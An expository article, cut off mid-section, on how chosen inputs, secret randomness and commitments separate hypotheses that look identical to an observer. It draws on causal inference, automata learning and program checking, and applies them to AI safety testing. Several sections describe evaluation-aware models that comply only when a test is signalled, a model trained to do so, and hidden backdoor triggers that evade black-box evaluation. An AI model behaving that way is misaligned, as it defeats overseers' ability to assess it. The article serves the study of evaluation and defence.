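# How chosen tests, secret randomness and interaction separate hypotheses that look the same to an observer

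## What it means for two hypotheses to look the same

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they assign the same probabilities to everything an observer can see. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when two different settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data, so no amount of data will reveal which setting is true. Economists face the same problem with rival accounts of how an economy works, and philosophers of science face it with rival theories that make all the same testable predictions.

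The problem also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers judge whether a model is safe to release largely by how it behaves in tests. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when its surroundings look like a test can produce identical test results.

Watching is only one way to learn about a system, though. A tester can also choose what to feed it, make random choices that it cannot see, or question it about something it has already asserted. Each of these changes what there is to observe, and two hypotheses that agreed about the old observations may disagree about the new ones. Much of the theory comes from causal inference, cryptography and quantum physics, and is older than the language models to which people now want to apply it. Two words serve for all these fields at once. The tester is the party trying to learn which hypothesis is true, and the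 subject is the system under test. (Writers on interactive proofs say "verifier" and "prover"; people who test AI models say "evaluator".)

### Why a cleverer observer does no better

Whether two hypotheses are equivalent depends on the procedure, which is a full description of which inputs the tester supplies, when they are supplied, and what the tester records. Under a hypothesis $H$, the procedure yields each possible record $o$ with some probability $P_H(o)$. $H_0$ and $H_1$ are observationally equivalent under that procedure if $P_{H_0}(o) = P_{H_1}(o)$ for every record $o$.

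Now let an observer of any ability study the record and give a verdict, perhaps with the help of some private dice. The probability of a verdict $v$ is

$$\Pr(v \mid H) = \sum_o P_H(o)\,\Pr(\text{observer answers } v \mid o).$$

The second factor in the sum is the same under both hypotheses because the observer's verdict depends only on the record and the dice. The first factor is the same by assumption, so every verdict has the same probability under both hypotheses. An observer who says "dangerous" in 90% of the cases where the subject is dangerous will also say it in 90% of the cases where the subject is harmless.

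This argument applies to any observer, including one far more intelligent than any human. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because the record multiplies the prior odds by $P_1(o)/P_0(o)$, which is 1, and so leaves them unchanged. Intelligence can still help in other ways. A more intelligent observer may start from better prior odds, for example by knowing how the subject was built, or may find a difference in a complicated record that others would miss. Most importantly here, it may think of a different procedure that could distinguish the hypotheses.

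### Almost the same, and how to measure it

Exact equality is rare outside theory, so it helps to have a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \max_A |P_0(A) - P_1(A)| = \tfrac12 \sum_o |P_0(o) - P_1(o)|.$$

The distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no record can occur under both. In *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, a survey of methods for judging a random source from samples, Canonne (2023) prefers this distance partly because processing the data can never increase it. Summaries, statistics and learned classifiers can therefore preserve or lose a difference, but they cannot create one. The argument about verdicts above is the special case in which the distance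 is zero.

The distance also has a direct meaning as a rate of error. The course notes *Lecture 11* explain it with a game. Alice tosses a fair coin out of Bob's sight, draws one sample from $P_0$ or $P_1$ according to the result, and shows Bob the sample; Bob must say how the coin fell. Bob's best strategy wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. Put as an error, in the form that Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, use, the best possible test between two equally likely hypotheses goes wrong with probability

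$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)}{2}.$$

Let $S$ be the set of records on which the test answers $H_1$. The test errs when $H_0$ is true and the record falls in $S$, or when $H_1$ is true and the record falls outside $S$, so its error is $\tfrac12[P_0(S) + 1 - P_1(S)] = \tfrac12[1 - (P_1(S) - P_0(S))]$. The difference $P_1(S) - P_0(S)$ is at most the total variation distance, and equals it when $S$ contains exactly the records that are more likely under $H_1$. Private randomness cannot lower the minimum error, because a randomized test's error is an average of the errors of tests of this kind.

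The bound is also used outside statistics. The paper *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026) restates it for numerical analysts as a limit on any algorithm that has access only to the sample. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) derives the same expression for AI testing, as a step toward lower bounds for hidden triggers (rare input conditions under which a system behaves differently).

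Suppose a safe model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request 90% of the time and an unsafe one refuses 80% of the time. After a single request, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the best test errs 45% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. After ten independent requests, the best rule is to answer "unsafe" if the model complied at least twice, and the error falls to 32%. After a hundred, with a threshold of fifteen, it is a little under 8%. But if both models refuse 90% of the time during the test, the distance stays at 0 and the error at 50%, however many requests the tester makes.

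The number of samples a tester needs depends on where the two distributions differ. According to *Lecture 11*, telling a fair coin from one that favors heads by a margin $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. Telling a coin that never lands heads from one that does so with probability $\varepsilon$ takes only about $1/\varepsilon$, because a single head rules out the first coin. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic for testing AI models, because Bob knows both distributions in Alice's game and lacks only the result of the coin toss, while someone testing a model seldom knows what record an unsafe one would leave.

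### A theorem about testing AI models

In 2026 Igor Santos-Grueiro applied this reasoning to alignment, the question of whether an AI model follows the norms its designers intend. The theorem relies on two definitions. An evaluation regime is a finite protocol of interaction, with a bounded set of situations in which the evaluator can observe the model. Only some of all possible histories can occur within the regime. A policy is the model's rule for turning what it has seen into what it does, and an evaluation-aware policy is one that can depend on a signal correlated with the regime. The signal may be an announcement that a test is under way, a habit of formatting or a typical style of question. A policy can therefore be evaluation-aware even if the model does not recognize that it is being tested.

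Suppose that under one hypothesis the model follows the intended norms in every situation. By the theorem, there is another hypothesis that gives the same probabilities to every record the evaluator could collect, but under which the model breaks those norms somewhere outside the regime. The policy in this second hypothesis copies the good policy wherever the regime's signal is present and differs from it elsewhere. Perfect compliance therefore shows only that the model's policy is one of those that comply under this regime, not which one it is.

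Santos-Grueiro is explicit that the result may fail without its assumptions. It assumes that the testing regime is finite and fixed and reveals only the model's behavior, not its internal workings; that the model can react to signs of the regime; and that the hypotheses under consideration include policies that differ only outside it. Part of the conclusion would hold even if the model could not recognize the regime, since no finite test covers every input. If the model can recognize it, more tests of the same recognizable kind do not help, because the new questions carry the same signal as the old ones. An accompanying information-theoretic bound also does not require an explicit signal.

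Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated grid world and two agents, one robust and one that relies on a cue in its surroundings. In the test, where the cue was always present, the agents failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of 100,000 episodes each, a difference of about one episode. In the simulated deployment (the system's real use), where the cue was sometimes missing, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the other in 48.4%. By the error formula, an observer with the same ability as in the test will misidentify an agent picked by a fair coin about 26% of the time after one deployment episode, and about 0.2% of the time after ten independent episodes.

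A second demonstration used a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Santos-Grueiro trained it on roughly 1,500 examples to print a "refuse" label after one standard preamble, which stood for evaluation, and a "comply" label after another, which stood for deployment. It did so every time on new requests with the same two preambles. This shows that a current kind of model can easily be trained to follow such a policy, but not how often ordinary training produces one, since Santos-Grueiro put the rule there on purpose.

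When Santos-Grueiro reworded the preambles, the model printed the right label in 15.9% of 2,880 trials and no valid label in two thirds of them. It printed "Refuse" in 458 of the 1,440 trials with preambles that meant evaluation and in 501 of the 1,440 with preambles that meant deployment, so the trained switch had almost disappeared. The experiment had no second model trained always to refuse, and such a model might also have stopped printing valid labels. Still, rewording the preambles without changing their meaning produced a very different record, so equivalence under one preamble does not establish equivalence under another.

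### What a tester can add

None of this contradicts the theorem. Each regime has a deceptive policy that fits it, but it does not follow that one policy fits every regime. The subject has the advantage when the tester fixes the procedure first and the subject can adapt to it. The advantage may pass to the tester if the subject must settle its behavior first or cannot tell which procedure it is facing. There are three main ways to bring that about.

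The simplest way to separate two such hypotheses is to choose the inputs instead of waiting for them. Suppose a lamp lights whenever a fan starts. Either the fan's switch powers the lamp, or a hidden timer drives both. Years of watching won't distinguish the two hypotheses, because they predict the same observations. But if someone starts the fan by hand at a time when it doesn't normally run, the lamp will light only if the fan's switch powers it.

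Choosing the test is not enough if the subject can see the choice and adjust to it, but making the choice random and secret helps. Suppose a man claims that he can tell two wines apart by taste. If he can see the bottles, a fraud does as well as a connoisseur. If the host instead tosses a coin to pick the bottle and pours out of sight, a connoisseur is right every time and a fraud half the time, so the total variation distance between their results for one glass rises from 0 to ½. With ten glasses and a fresh toss for each, the fraud gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts on average. Computer scientists use the term "private coins" for random choices that the subject never sees, or sees only after answering.

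A tester can also ask the question after the subject has made a commitment, a message that fixes the subject's position before the tester draws the next challenge. Suppose a merchant claims to have receipts for all 100 entries in a ledger but has them for only 95. If the auditor announces which entries to check before the merchant hands over the ledger, the merchant can rewrite those entries to match the receipts he has. Handing over the ledger is the commitment, because the merchant cannot change the entries afterward. Twenty random draws, with repeats allowed, will then hit at least one of the five bad entries with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The auditor can make these draws in full view of the merchant. Such draws are public coins, which the subject sees as soon as the tester makes them but cannot predict beforehand.

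### A public strategy with a secret coin

The game of matching pennies shows that the tester needs to keep much less than the whole method secret. This matters because methods leak and a clever subject can often guess them. In the game, Anna and Ben each lay down a penny, heads or tails, at the same moment. Ben wins if the two match, and Anna wins if they differ.

Suppose Anna always tosses her penny and covers it, and tells Ben in advance that she will. If Ben shows heads with probability $q$, the pennies match, and Ben wins, with probability $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$. This doesn't depend on $q$, so knowing Anna's strategy doesn't help him. If she instead announces that she will show heads 60% of the time, he can always show heads and win 60% of the games. If he can see her penny before he moves, he can win every game. Anna can therefore announce her strategy safely as long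 as the toss is fair and she hides each result until Ben has moved.

The equivalence argument also applies with the roles exchanged. Ben's move depends only on what he can see, which has the same distribution whether the coin shows heads or tails, so he can't guess better than chance, however intelligent he is. The error formula also applies. Suppose Anna's hand twitches before 70% of her heads and 40% of her tails. The total variation distance between the two distributions of what Ben sees is then 0.3, and he can win 65% of the games. Similarly, if a subject picks up faint signs of what its tester is doing, the total variation distance of those signs limits how well it can guess.

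### Three kinds of subject

How much a tester needs chosen tests, secret randomness and interaction depends on what is being tested. A fixed function, such as a pocket calculator, gives an answer that depends only on the current input, perhaps with some random noise. The tester can try inputs in any order and repeat them, and what they learn about one input remains valid. Keeping the tests secret matters only because whoever built the function could have fitted it to a published list.

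A subject with memory is harder to test because its answers can depend on everything that came before. The same question may get different answers, and the subject may learn to recognize tests after a long series of them. Resetting the subject before each question, or putting each question to a separate copy, removes this difficulty if the tester can do either.

Other subjects model the tester, as a chess player models an opponent. They predict what the tester will ask and what will follow from each answer, and they choose their answers accordingly. The test then influences the behavior it is supposed to measure, so adding a new probe may change the answers to the old ones. These are the only subjects that put the tester in a game like matching pennies, where each player tries to predict the other's choice.

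Language models do not fit neatly into one class. A model with fixed parameters is a (random) function of its input text at the start of a conversation. Within a conversation, the earlier turns act as memory. Whether a particular model also models its tester has to be determined by experiment. Santos-Grueiro's trained Llama shows that evaluation awareness in the theorem's sense requires very little memory or modeling of the tester, since it reacted to a preamble, which a fixed function can do.

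### Completeness and soundness

If a subject may adapt, a test must do more than tell one particular good subject from one particular bad one. The theory of interactive proofs therefore judges a test by two guarantees. Completeness means that the tester accepts a true claim with high probability when the subject defends it honestly. Soundness means that the tester accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, whatever strategy the subject uses, including strategies the tester has not thought of.

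The audit has both guarantees. An honest merchant with all 100 receipts always passes. A merchant with five or more bad entries passes twenty draws with probability at most $0.95^{20}$, about 36%, however he arranges the ledger, and ninety draws lower this bound to just under 1%. If a tester accepts true claims with probability at least $c$ and false ones with probability at most $s$, the acceptance probabilities differ by at least $c - s$, so the total variation distance between the records is also at least $c - s$. With $c = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, a judge who considers the two cases equally likely can get the error down to half a percent or less, whatever strategy a cheating merchant uses.

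The guarantee does not cover a merchant with a single bad entry, who passes the twenty draws 82% of the time. Tests of random sources have a similar gap. A testing algorithm, as Canonne defines it, must with high probability accept a source that has the desired property and reject one whose total variation distance from the property exceeds a set margin, but it guarantees nothing for sources in between. The source in Canonne's setting does not react to the test, so a tester can reduce an error probability of one third to any level $\delta$ by taking the majority verdict of about $18\ln(1/\delta)$ independent runs, or 125 for an error of one in a thousand. If the subject can remember and adapt, repetition is safe only when each run's guarantee still holds given everything the subject saw in earlier runs. Reusing the same random coins breaks this condition, because the subject has already seen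 their outcomes.

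## Choosing the inputs: causal graphs, sealed machines and hidden triggers

Two bits, $X$ and $Y$, are each 1 half the time, and they agree in 80% of observations. $X$ may be a fair coin toss that $Y$ copies with 80% reliability, or $Y$ may be the coin toss and $X$ the copy. Under either hypothesis, the pairs 00 and 11 each have probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and 01 and 10 each have probability 0.1. Nobody can therefore tell from a list of such pairs, however long, which bit copies the other.

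Researchers draw hypotheses like these as causal graphs, in which an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that changing $X$ can change $Y$. Suppose a tester tosses a coin and sets $X$ to the result. If $X$ causes $Y$, the two still agree 80% of the time. If $Y$ causes $X$, setting $X$ by coin toss removes the only arrow between them, and the agreement drops to 50%. For a single trial, the total variation distance between the two hypotheses' predictions is 0.3, so the best guess is wrong 35% of the time. After twenty trials, a tester who answers "$X$ causes $Y$" when there are at least fourteen agreements is wrong about 7% of the time.

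There is a third possibility. A hidden bit $U$ may drive both variables, so that $X$ always equals $U$ and $Y$ equals $U$ 80% of the time. Setting $X$ by a coin then gives 50% agreement, just as it does when $Y$ causes $X$. The tester needs a second experiment, in which the coin sets $Y$:

| Hypothesis | Agreement when the tester only watches | Agreement when a coin sets $X$ | Agreement when a coin sets $Y$ |
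|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ causes $Y$ | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| $Y$ causes $X$ | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden $U$ causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

### Why the coin must be independent

The coin works only if the hidden causes of $Y$ have no connection with it. Let $X = 1$ mean that a patient takes a drug, $Y = 1$ that the patient recovers, and $U = 1$ that the patient was in good health to begin with. Suppose the drug is useless, and a doctor decides who gets it. If the doctor's choice matches $U$ with probability $p$, then drug and recovery agree with probability

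$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

A coin, with $p = \tfrac12$, gives 50%, which correctly shows no effect. A doctor who tends to pick the healthier patients, with $p = 0.75$, gets 65%. A doctor who always picks them gets 80%, the same result a working drug would produce.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, credit the remedy to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the 1930s proposed drawing the treatment from a known probability distribution that is independent of all the other variables. The tester then doesn't need to know whether there are hidden causes or what they are. The draw doesn't have to be secret either, as long as the variables do not react to the tester's plans.

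However, setting a variable by a coin flip removes every other influence on it, so the experiment can show what the variable affects but not what normally affects it. This is why setting $X$ alone could not separate the last two rows of the table.

### How many experiments a causal graph needs

With many variables, a tester also has to decide which ones to randomize together. Geneticists, for example, can suppress several genes at once. Eberhardt and colleagues asked how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to find every arrow among $N$ variables. If each experiment randomizes only one variable, it takes $N-1$ experiments, even if the tester chooses each one based on earlier results. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, about $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments are enough.

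The saving comes from what one experiment shows about each pair of variables. If coins set exactly one of the two, the tester learns whether an arrow runs from that one to the other. If coins set neither, the tester can learn from the statistical dependence among the variables whether an arrow joins the pair, though not always which way it points. If coins set both, the tester learns nothing about the pair, because the coins have cut any arrow between them. After one experiment of the first kind and one of the second, the tester knows whether an arrow joins the pair and, if so, which way it points.

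A tester can label eight variables 000 to 111 and run three experiments. The first randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, the second randomizes the four whose second digit is 1, and the third randomizes the four whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in some digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomizes exactly one of the two. A fourth experiment, in which the tester only observes, then shows which pairs are joined. Randomizing one variable at a time would take seven experiments instead of four. With 1,024 variables, the labeling method takes 11 experiments and the one-at-a-time method takes 1,023. A tester who can randomize at most 64 of the 1,024 at once can finish in 63 experiments.

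These numbers leave out sample size, because each "experiment" stands for as many trials as are needed to establish which variables are independent of which. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume no feedback loops, no biased sample selection, no effects that cancel out exactly and, most importantly, no hidden common causes. For two variables, their formula gives two experiments, one where the experimenter sets $X$ and one where the experimenter only observes. In the table above, the columns for these two experiments do not distinguish a hidden common cause $U$ from $Y$ causing $X$.

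### Moore's sealed machines

Unlike the bits in a causal graph, which start afresh in every trial, a machine with memory keeps its state between tests, so one test can spoil the next. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what a tester can learn about such a machine from its inputs and outputs alone.

A finite-state machine can be pictured as a sealed box with some buttons and a lamp. The box is always in one of a finite number of internal states. When a button is pressed, the next state depends only on the current state and the button. The lamp is on in some states and off in others. Yannakakis (2006), in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, gives the example of a telephone, whose states include "idle" and "dial tone" and whose inputs include lifting the receiver and entering a digit.

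Moore's first theorem is that, for some machines, no test is guaranteed to reveal the starting state, even though for any two states there is a test that tells them apart. A machine with four states is enough to show this. Suppose the lamp is off in states A, B and C and on in state D. The left button takes A and C to D, and takes B to A. The right button takes A and B to C, and takes C to D. Either button takes D to B. A left press therefore distinguishes B from A and C, and a right press distinguishes C from A and B.

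But if the box starts in A, a tester with only one box can never find that out. A left press sends A and C to the same state, so nothing the tester does afterward can show which of the two the box started in. A right press does the same to A and B. With two identical boxes in the same starting state, the tester can press left on one and right on the other, and the two lamps together show whether the boxes started in A.

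Choosing each press based on the last output can also make a test much shorter. Yannakakis considers a tester who has the full diagram of an $n$-state machine and wants to find its starting state. If an adaptive test exists, it needs at most on the order of $n^2$ presses, whereas a sequence fixed in advance may have to be exponentially long.

Moore's second theorem concerns a tester who lacks the diagram. After any finite set of experiments, some other machine would have given all the same results, although a further experiment could tell it from the real one. One such machine is a copy of the real one with an added counter that reverses the lamp after one more press than in the longest experiment. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about AI testing, seventy years later, uses a similar construction.

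The counter takes up states, however, so a limit on the number of states also limits how long a difference can stay hidden. If two machines with at most $n$ states each behave differently, some sequence of at most $2n-2$ presses after a reset (an operation that returns the machine to its starting state) will tell them apart. A tester who knows that the machine has at most four states and two buttons can therefore try all 64 sequences of six presses, with a reset before each, and determine its behavior completely. The tester must already know the limit on states from how the machine was built, because the presses cannot reveal it.

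### Learning a machine from chosen inputs

Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical, since for ten states and ten buttons there are $10^{18}$ of them. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that needs far fewer, if the learner can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the lamp is on after a particular sequence of presses from a reset. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete guess at the machine, and a teacher who knows the machine either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the guess is wrong.

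The algorithm relies on the fact that if two sequences of presses lead to the same state, adding the same ending to both always gives the same lamp. So a single ending that gives different results proves that the states are different. The learner keeps a table with a row for each state found so far and a column for each ending that has been useful for telling states apart.

The Oxford course notes *DFA learning* use the example of a machine with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp. The lamp is on when the number of b presses so far has remainder 3 when divided by 4, and the a button has no effect. The learner knows none of this, and a run can go as follows.

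1. The learner finds the lamp off at the start, after a and after b. Nothing yet separates these three situations, so the first guess is a machine with one state, whose lamp never lights. The teacher answers with the counterexample bbb.
2. The first guess treats b as leading back to the start. If that were right, the ending bb would give the same lamp after b as it does from the start. But bbb lights the lamp and bb doesn't, so b leads to a second state. The learner adds a row for b and a column for the ending bb.
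3. In the enlarged table, the sequence bb looks just like the start. The second guess therefore has two states, with b switching between them, and a lamp that still never lights. The teacher can give bbb again. This time the learner finds that one more b lights the lamp after bb but not from the start, so bb leads to a third state. The learner adds a row for bb and a column for the ending b.
4. The learner now checks where a b press leads from the third state. The lamp is on after bbb, which matches no existing row, so this is a fourth state. One more b gives a row identical to the first. The third guess is a ring of four states, and the teacher confirms it.

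The finished table has a different pattern in each row:

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after b | Lamp after bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| bb | off | on | off |
| bbb | on | off | off |

In this run the learner asks about 19 different sequences and makes three guesses. For a machine with $m$ states and $s$ buttons, *DFA learning* gives an upper limit of $m^2(1+s)$ membership queries to fill the table, plus about $m \log n$ to analyze the counterexamples, where $n$ is the length of the longest one. For ten states and ten buttons, the first term is 1,100 queries.

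The algorithm needs a reliable reset, but Rivest and Schapire later found an efficient randomized method for machines without one. According to the review article *model learning*, faster algorithms have appeared since 1987, but the most efficient ones in use still follow Angluin's division of labor between learner and teacher.

### The same machine, learned by watching

Suppose the learner cannot choose the sequences and only receives random ones, each labelled with whether the lamp was on at the end. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that an efficient method for learning finite-state machines from such examples would break the RSA cryptosystem and factor a class of large numbers that cryptographers rely on. This holds even if the method predicts the lamp only slightly better than a coin toss, and whatever form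 its predictions take.

The proof treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can produce any number of pairs of messages and their encrypted versions. Each pair, read backward, is an example of decryption. Someone who could learn decryption from such examples could read other people's messages. Kearns and Valiant showed that, with examples in a suitable form, the rule to be learned is simple enough for the result to cover Boolean formulas. An earlier result by Pitt and Warmuth extends it to small finite-state machines.

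This obstacle is different from observational equivalence. The examples contain enough information for an observer with unlimited computing time to find a small machine that fits them by trying all small machines in turn, whereas extra computing power would not help an observer tell the two causal graphs apart. Kearns and Valiant point out that their theorem and Angluin's algorithm together show that membership queries add real power for a learner with realistic resources. They also note that random examples can replace Angluin's teacher. The learner then accepts a guess once it has passed enough random tests, and can be confident only that the guess is right on most sequences of the kind tested.

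### The combination lock

That last qualification matters for a lock, such as a box with ten digit buttons that opens when someone enters the right six digits after a reset. The lock needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six. A wrong combination gets the same response as any combination on a dummy lock that never opens. To tell the lock from the dummy, the tester has to enter the one combination in a million that works. A thousand different attempts include it with probability 0.001, so the total variation distance between the two records is also 0.001.

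Choosing each attempt based on earlier results doesn't help, because a failed attempt rules out one combination and gives no information about the rest. In the general form of the example, which Yannakakis credits to Moore, a tester facing a lock with $d$ buttons and $n$ states may have to try all $d^{\,n-1}$ combinations. Checking that a box matches a known design takes a test of moderate length if the box has no more states than the design. If the box may have $k$ extra hidden states, the test grows by a factor of $d^k$, because those states could form a lock. With ten buttons and six possible extra states, the test is a million times longer.

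This is consistent with Angluin's result because her algorithm relies on a teacher. By the formula above, it should learn a machine with seven states and ten buttons from fewer than 600 membership queries. The learner's first guess is that the box never opens, and any counterexample the teacher gives contains the combination. Someone facing a real lock has no such teacher. If they test the guess on random six-digit combinations instead, it will almost certainly pass, since it is right about 999,999 of the million combinations.

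If the lock clicked after each correct digit, the tester could find the digits one at a time, in at most 60 attempts. Choosing inputs is powerful when a partly right input produces a visible difference, which the lock is designed to prevent.

### Hidden triggers in AI models

A hidden trigger in an AI model can work like the combination if the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every other input. Srivastava calculates how badly an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs may misjudge such a model. Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a test input contains the trigger, and $\delta$ is the probability that a deployment input does. $L$ is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the number of tests.

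A passive evaluator draws all the test inputs at random from a fixed collection. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow. For a buyer in a snowy region, the condition that was rare in the tests comes up on almost every trip, so $\delta$ is far larger than $\varepsilon$. In such cases the evaluator's estimate of the risk in deployment has, in the worst case, an average error of at least

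$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the unsafe model's deployment risk exceeds the safe model's by $\delta L = 0.5$. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks is therefore off by at least 0.25. All thousand tests miss the trigger with probability $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$, and the two models then produce identical records. By the two-hypothesis error formula, the evaluator picks the wrong side at least 45% of the time, so the expected error is at least about $0.25 \times 0.452 \approx 0.113$.

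The bound somewhat understates the evaluator's minimum error, which rises to 0.226 when error on both sides of the midpoint is counted. An evaluator who ran no tests and always guessed the midpoint would be off by 0.25, so the thousand tests help very little.

More tests do help eventually. Random tests take $1/\varepsilon$ attempts on average to hit the trigger, and $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ attempts give a probability of at least $1-\eta$ of hitting it. For a trigger present in one of every thousand test inputs, Srivastava gives an average of 1,000 tests, with 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the average is 10,000, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. These figures assume that the evaluator recognizes the bad behavior whenever the trigger produces it. If the behavior shows only one time in five, the evaluator needs five times as many tests.

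An adaptive evaluator may submit any input at all and choose each one in the light of earlier answers. To defeat every such strategy, Srivastava imagines a trigger set chosen at random from all possible inputs, in such a way that each input belongs to it with probability $\varepsilon$ and past misses give no clue to where it lies. Whatever the evaluator asks next, the chance of a hit is $\varepsilon$, so $m$ questions find the trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The average error in the worst case is then at least

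$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

which for the same numbers is $0.000025 \times 0.9 = 0.0000225$.

This is about 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound, but the adaptive evaluator is hardly any better at finding the trigger. Its chance of a hit is at most 10%, compared with 9.5% for the passive evaluator. The bound is smaller because an undiscovered trigger can do less harm. In deployment, the unsafe model misbehaves on half of all inputs in the passive case and on one in 10,000 on average in the adaptive case. The passive bound contains $\delta$ and the adaptive bound contains $\varepsilon$, and here $\delta$ is 5,000 times as large as $\varepsilon$. Both formulas are lower bounds on the error, and Srivastava leaves open whether any adaptive method can get close to the adaptive bound.

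Srivastava explains in a remark why $\delta$ has to drop out. If every input is equally likely to be a trigger, the average share of triggers among the inputs users send is also $\varepsilon$, whatever they ask. A trigger hidden well enough to escape every strategy of questioning will therefore also seldom go off in use. This holds on average over the possible trigger sets, and an unlucky set could still coincide with what users send. But with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the probability that a random set covers half or more of the inputs in deployment is at most $0.0001/0.5$, or one in 5,000.

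The exception is a deployment in which someone has information that the evaluator lacks. Someone who knows a secret trigger can use it routinely, even though an evaluator would almost never find it by guessing. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can look safe to any evaluator with realistic computing power and still behave unsafely throughout a deployment that has access to secret information.

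The missing information doesn't have to be a cryptographic secret. The car's evaluator could have tested it in snow, and would have if someone had said where the buyer lived. An adaptive evaluator with a fair idea of what users will send could try similar inputs. If half of those inputs contain the trigger, the chance that ten independent tries all miss it is 1 in 1,024. The passive bound is therefore alarming mainly for an evaluator who can't choose the inputs or doesn't know which ones to choose.

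It is also unclear how closely real triggers resemble the lock. Srivastava constructs the worst possible models, and says the bounds do not imply that ordinary training produces anything like them. Some existing methods for finding planted triggers test whether small changes to an input disturb the model's answer in a characteristic way, while others look inside the model for a separate cluster of activity. A trigger spread at random over all inputs leaves neither sign, but one that a model picked up in training may well leave at least one.

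Evaluation awareness fits the same framework. If a model misbehaves only when its input shows no signs of a test, the absence of those signs is the trigger. Almost all of the evaluator's inputs show such signs and most of the users' inputs don't, so $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $\delta$ is large, as with the car and the snow. Being free to choose any input helps the evaluator only if they write some that the model cannot tell from real use.

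## Checking a program with random inputs it cannot foresee

A tester looking for a hidden trigger has to find the right input by luck. Some computations don't require this search because their correct answers obey algebraic rules, and checking a randomly chosen instance of a rule can expose an error wherever it occurs.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers, the matrices $A$ and $B$, and returns a third, $C$. Repeating the work by the usual method takes $n^3$ multiplications for tables with $n$ rows, or a billion for $n = 1{,}000$. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that needs far fewer. The tester draws a column $r$ of $n$ random bits, computes $Br$ and then $A(Br)$, and compares the result with $Cr$. Each of the three products takes $n^2$ multiplications, so the whole check takes about three million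 for $n = 1{,}000$. If $C = AB$, the two results agree for every $r$.

Here is a small case in which the program's answer $C$ has two wrong entries:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\10&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

There are four possible columns $r$, and two of them expose the error:

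| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (5, 10) | fail |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (5, 12) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 22) | pass |

A wrong product of any size passes one round with probability at most ½. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose the entry $D_{jk}$ is not zero. Entry $j$ of $Dr$ is $D_{jk}r_k$ plus a sum that doesn't involve $r_k$. Once the other bits of $r$ are chosen, that sum is fixed, and at most one of the two values of $r_k$ makes the entry zero. Twenty rounds with fresh bits therefore miss the error at most about once in a million. Choosing the entries of $r$ from a larger set of numbers lowers the bound further. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking the work of a remote computer that runs a language model, gives a bound of $1/|\mathbb{F}|$ per round when the entries come from a finite number system $\mathbb{F}$,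 such as the remainders modulo a large prime.

A tester who always used $r = (1,1)$ would accept the wrong $C$ above every time, since $C$ only moves 1 from one entry of a row to its neighbor. Using twenty vectors that are available to the program in advance is no safer for a large product. Each vector puts one linear condition on the errors in a row's thousand entries, and many combinations of errors satisfy all twenty conditions.

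The tester must therefore draw $r$ after the program has delivered $C$, which serves as the commitment. After that, the coins can be public. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), on proofs that a company really ran the language model it promised, notes that the bound applies to a fixed incorrect product and that the auditor needs access to $A$ and $B$. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the check to a product that a language model supplies. The miss rate stays at ½ whatever the model has learned about its tester from earlier exchanges, because the matrices cannot change and each vector is new.

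How much computation the check saves depends on the task. As *Maverick* points out, if the program only multiplies a matrix by a single column, the check takes about as much computation as repeating the multiplication.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

Freivalds' check catches a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) gave a method that can do both for linear functions, those where $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. Multiplying by 7 and keeping the last two digits is an example, if addition also keeps only the last two digits.

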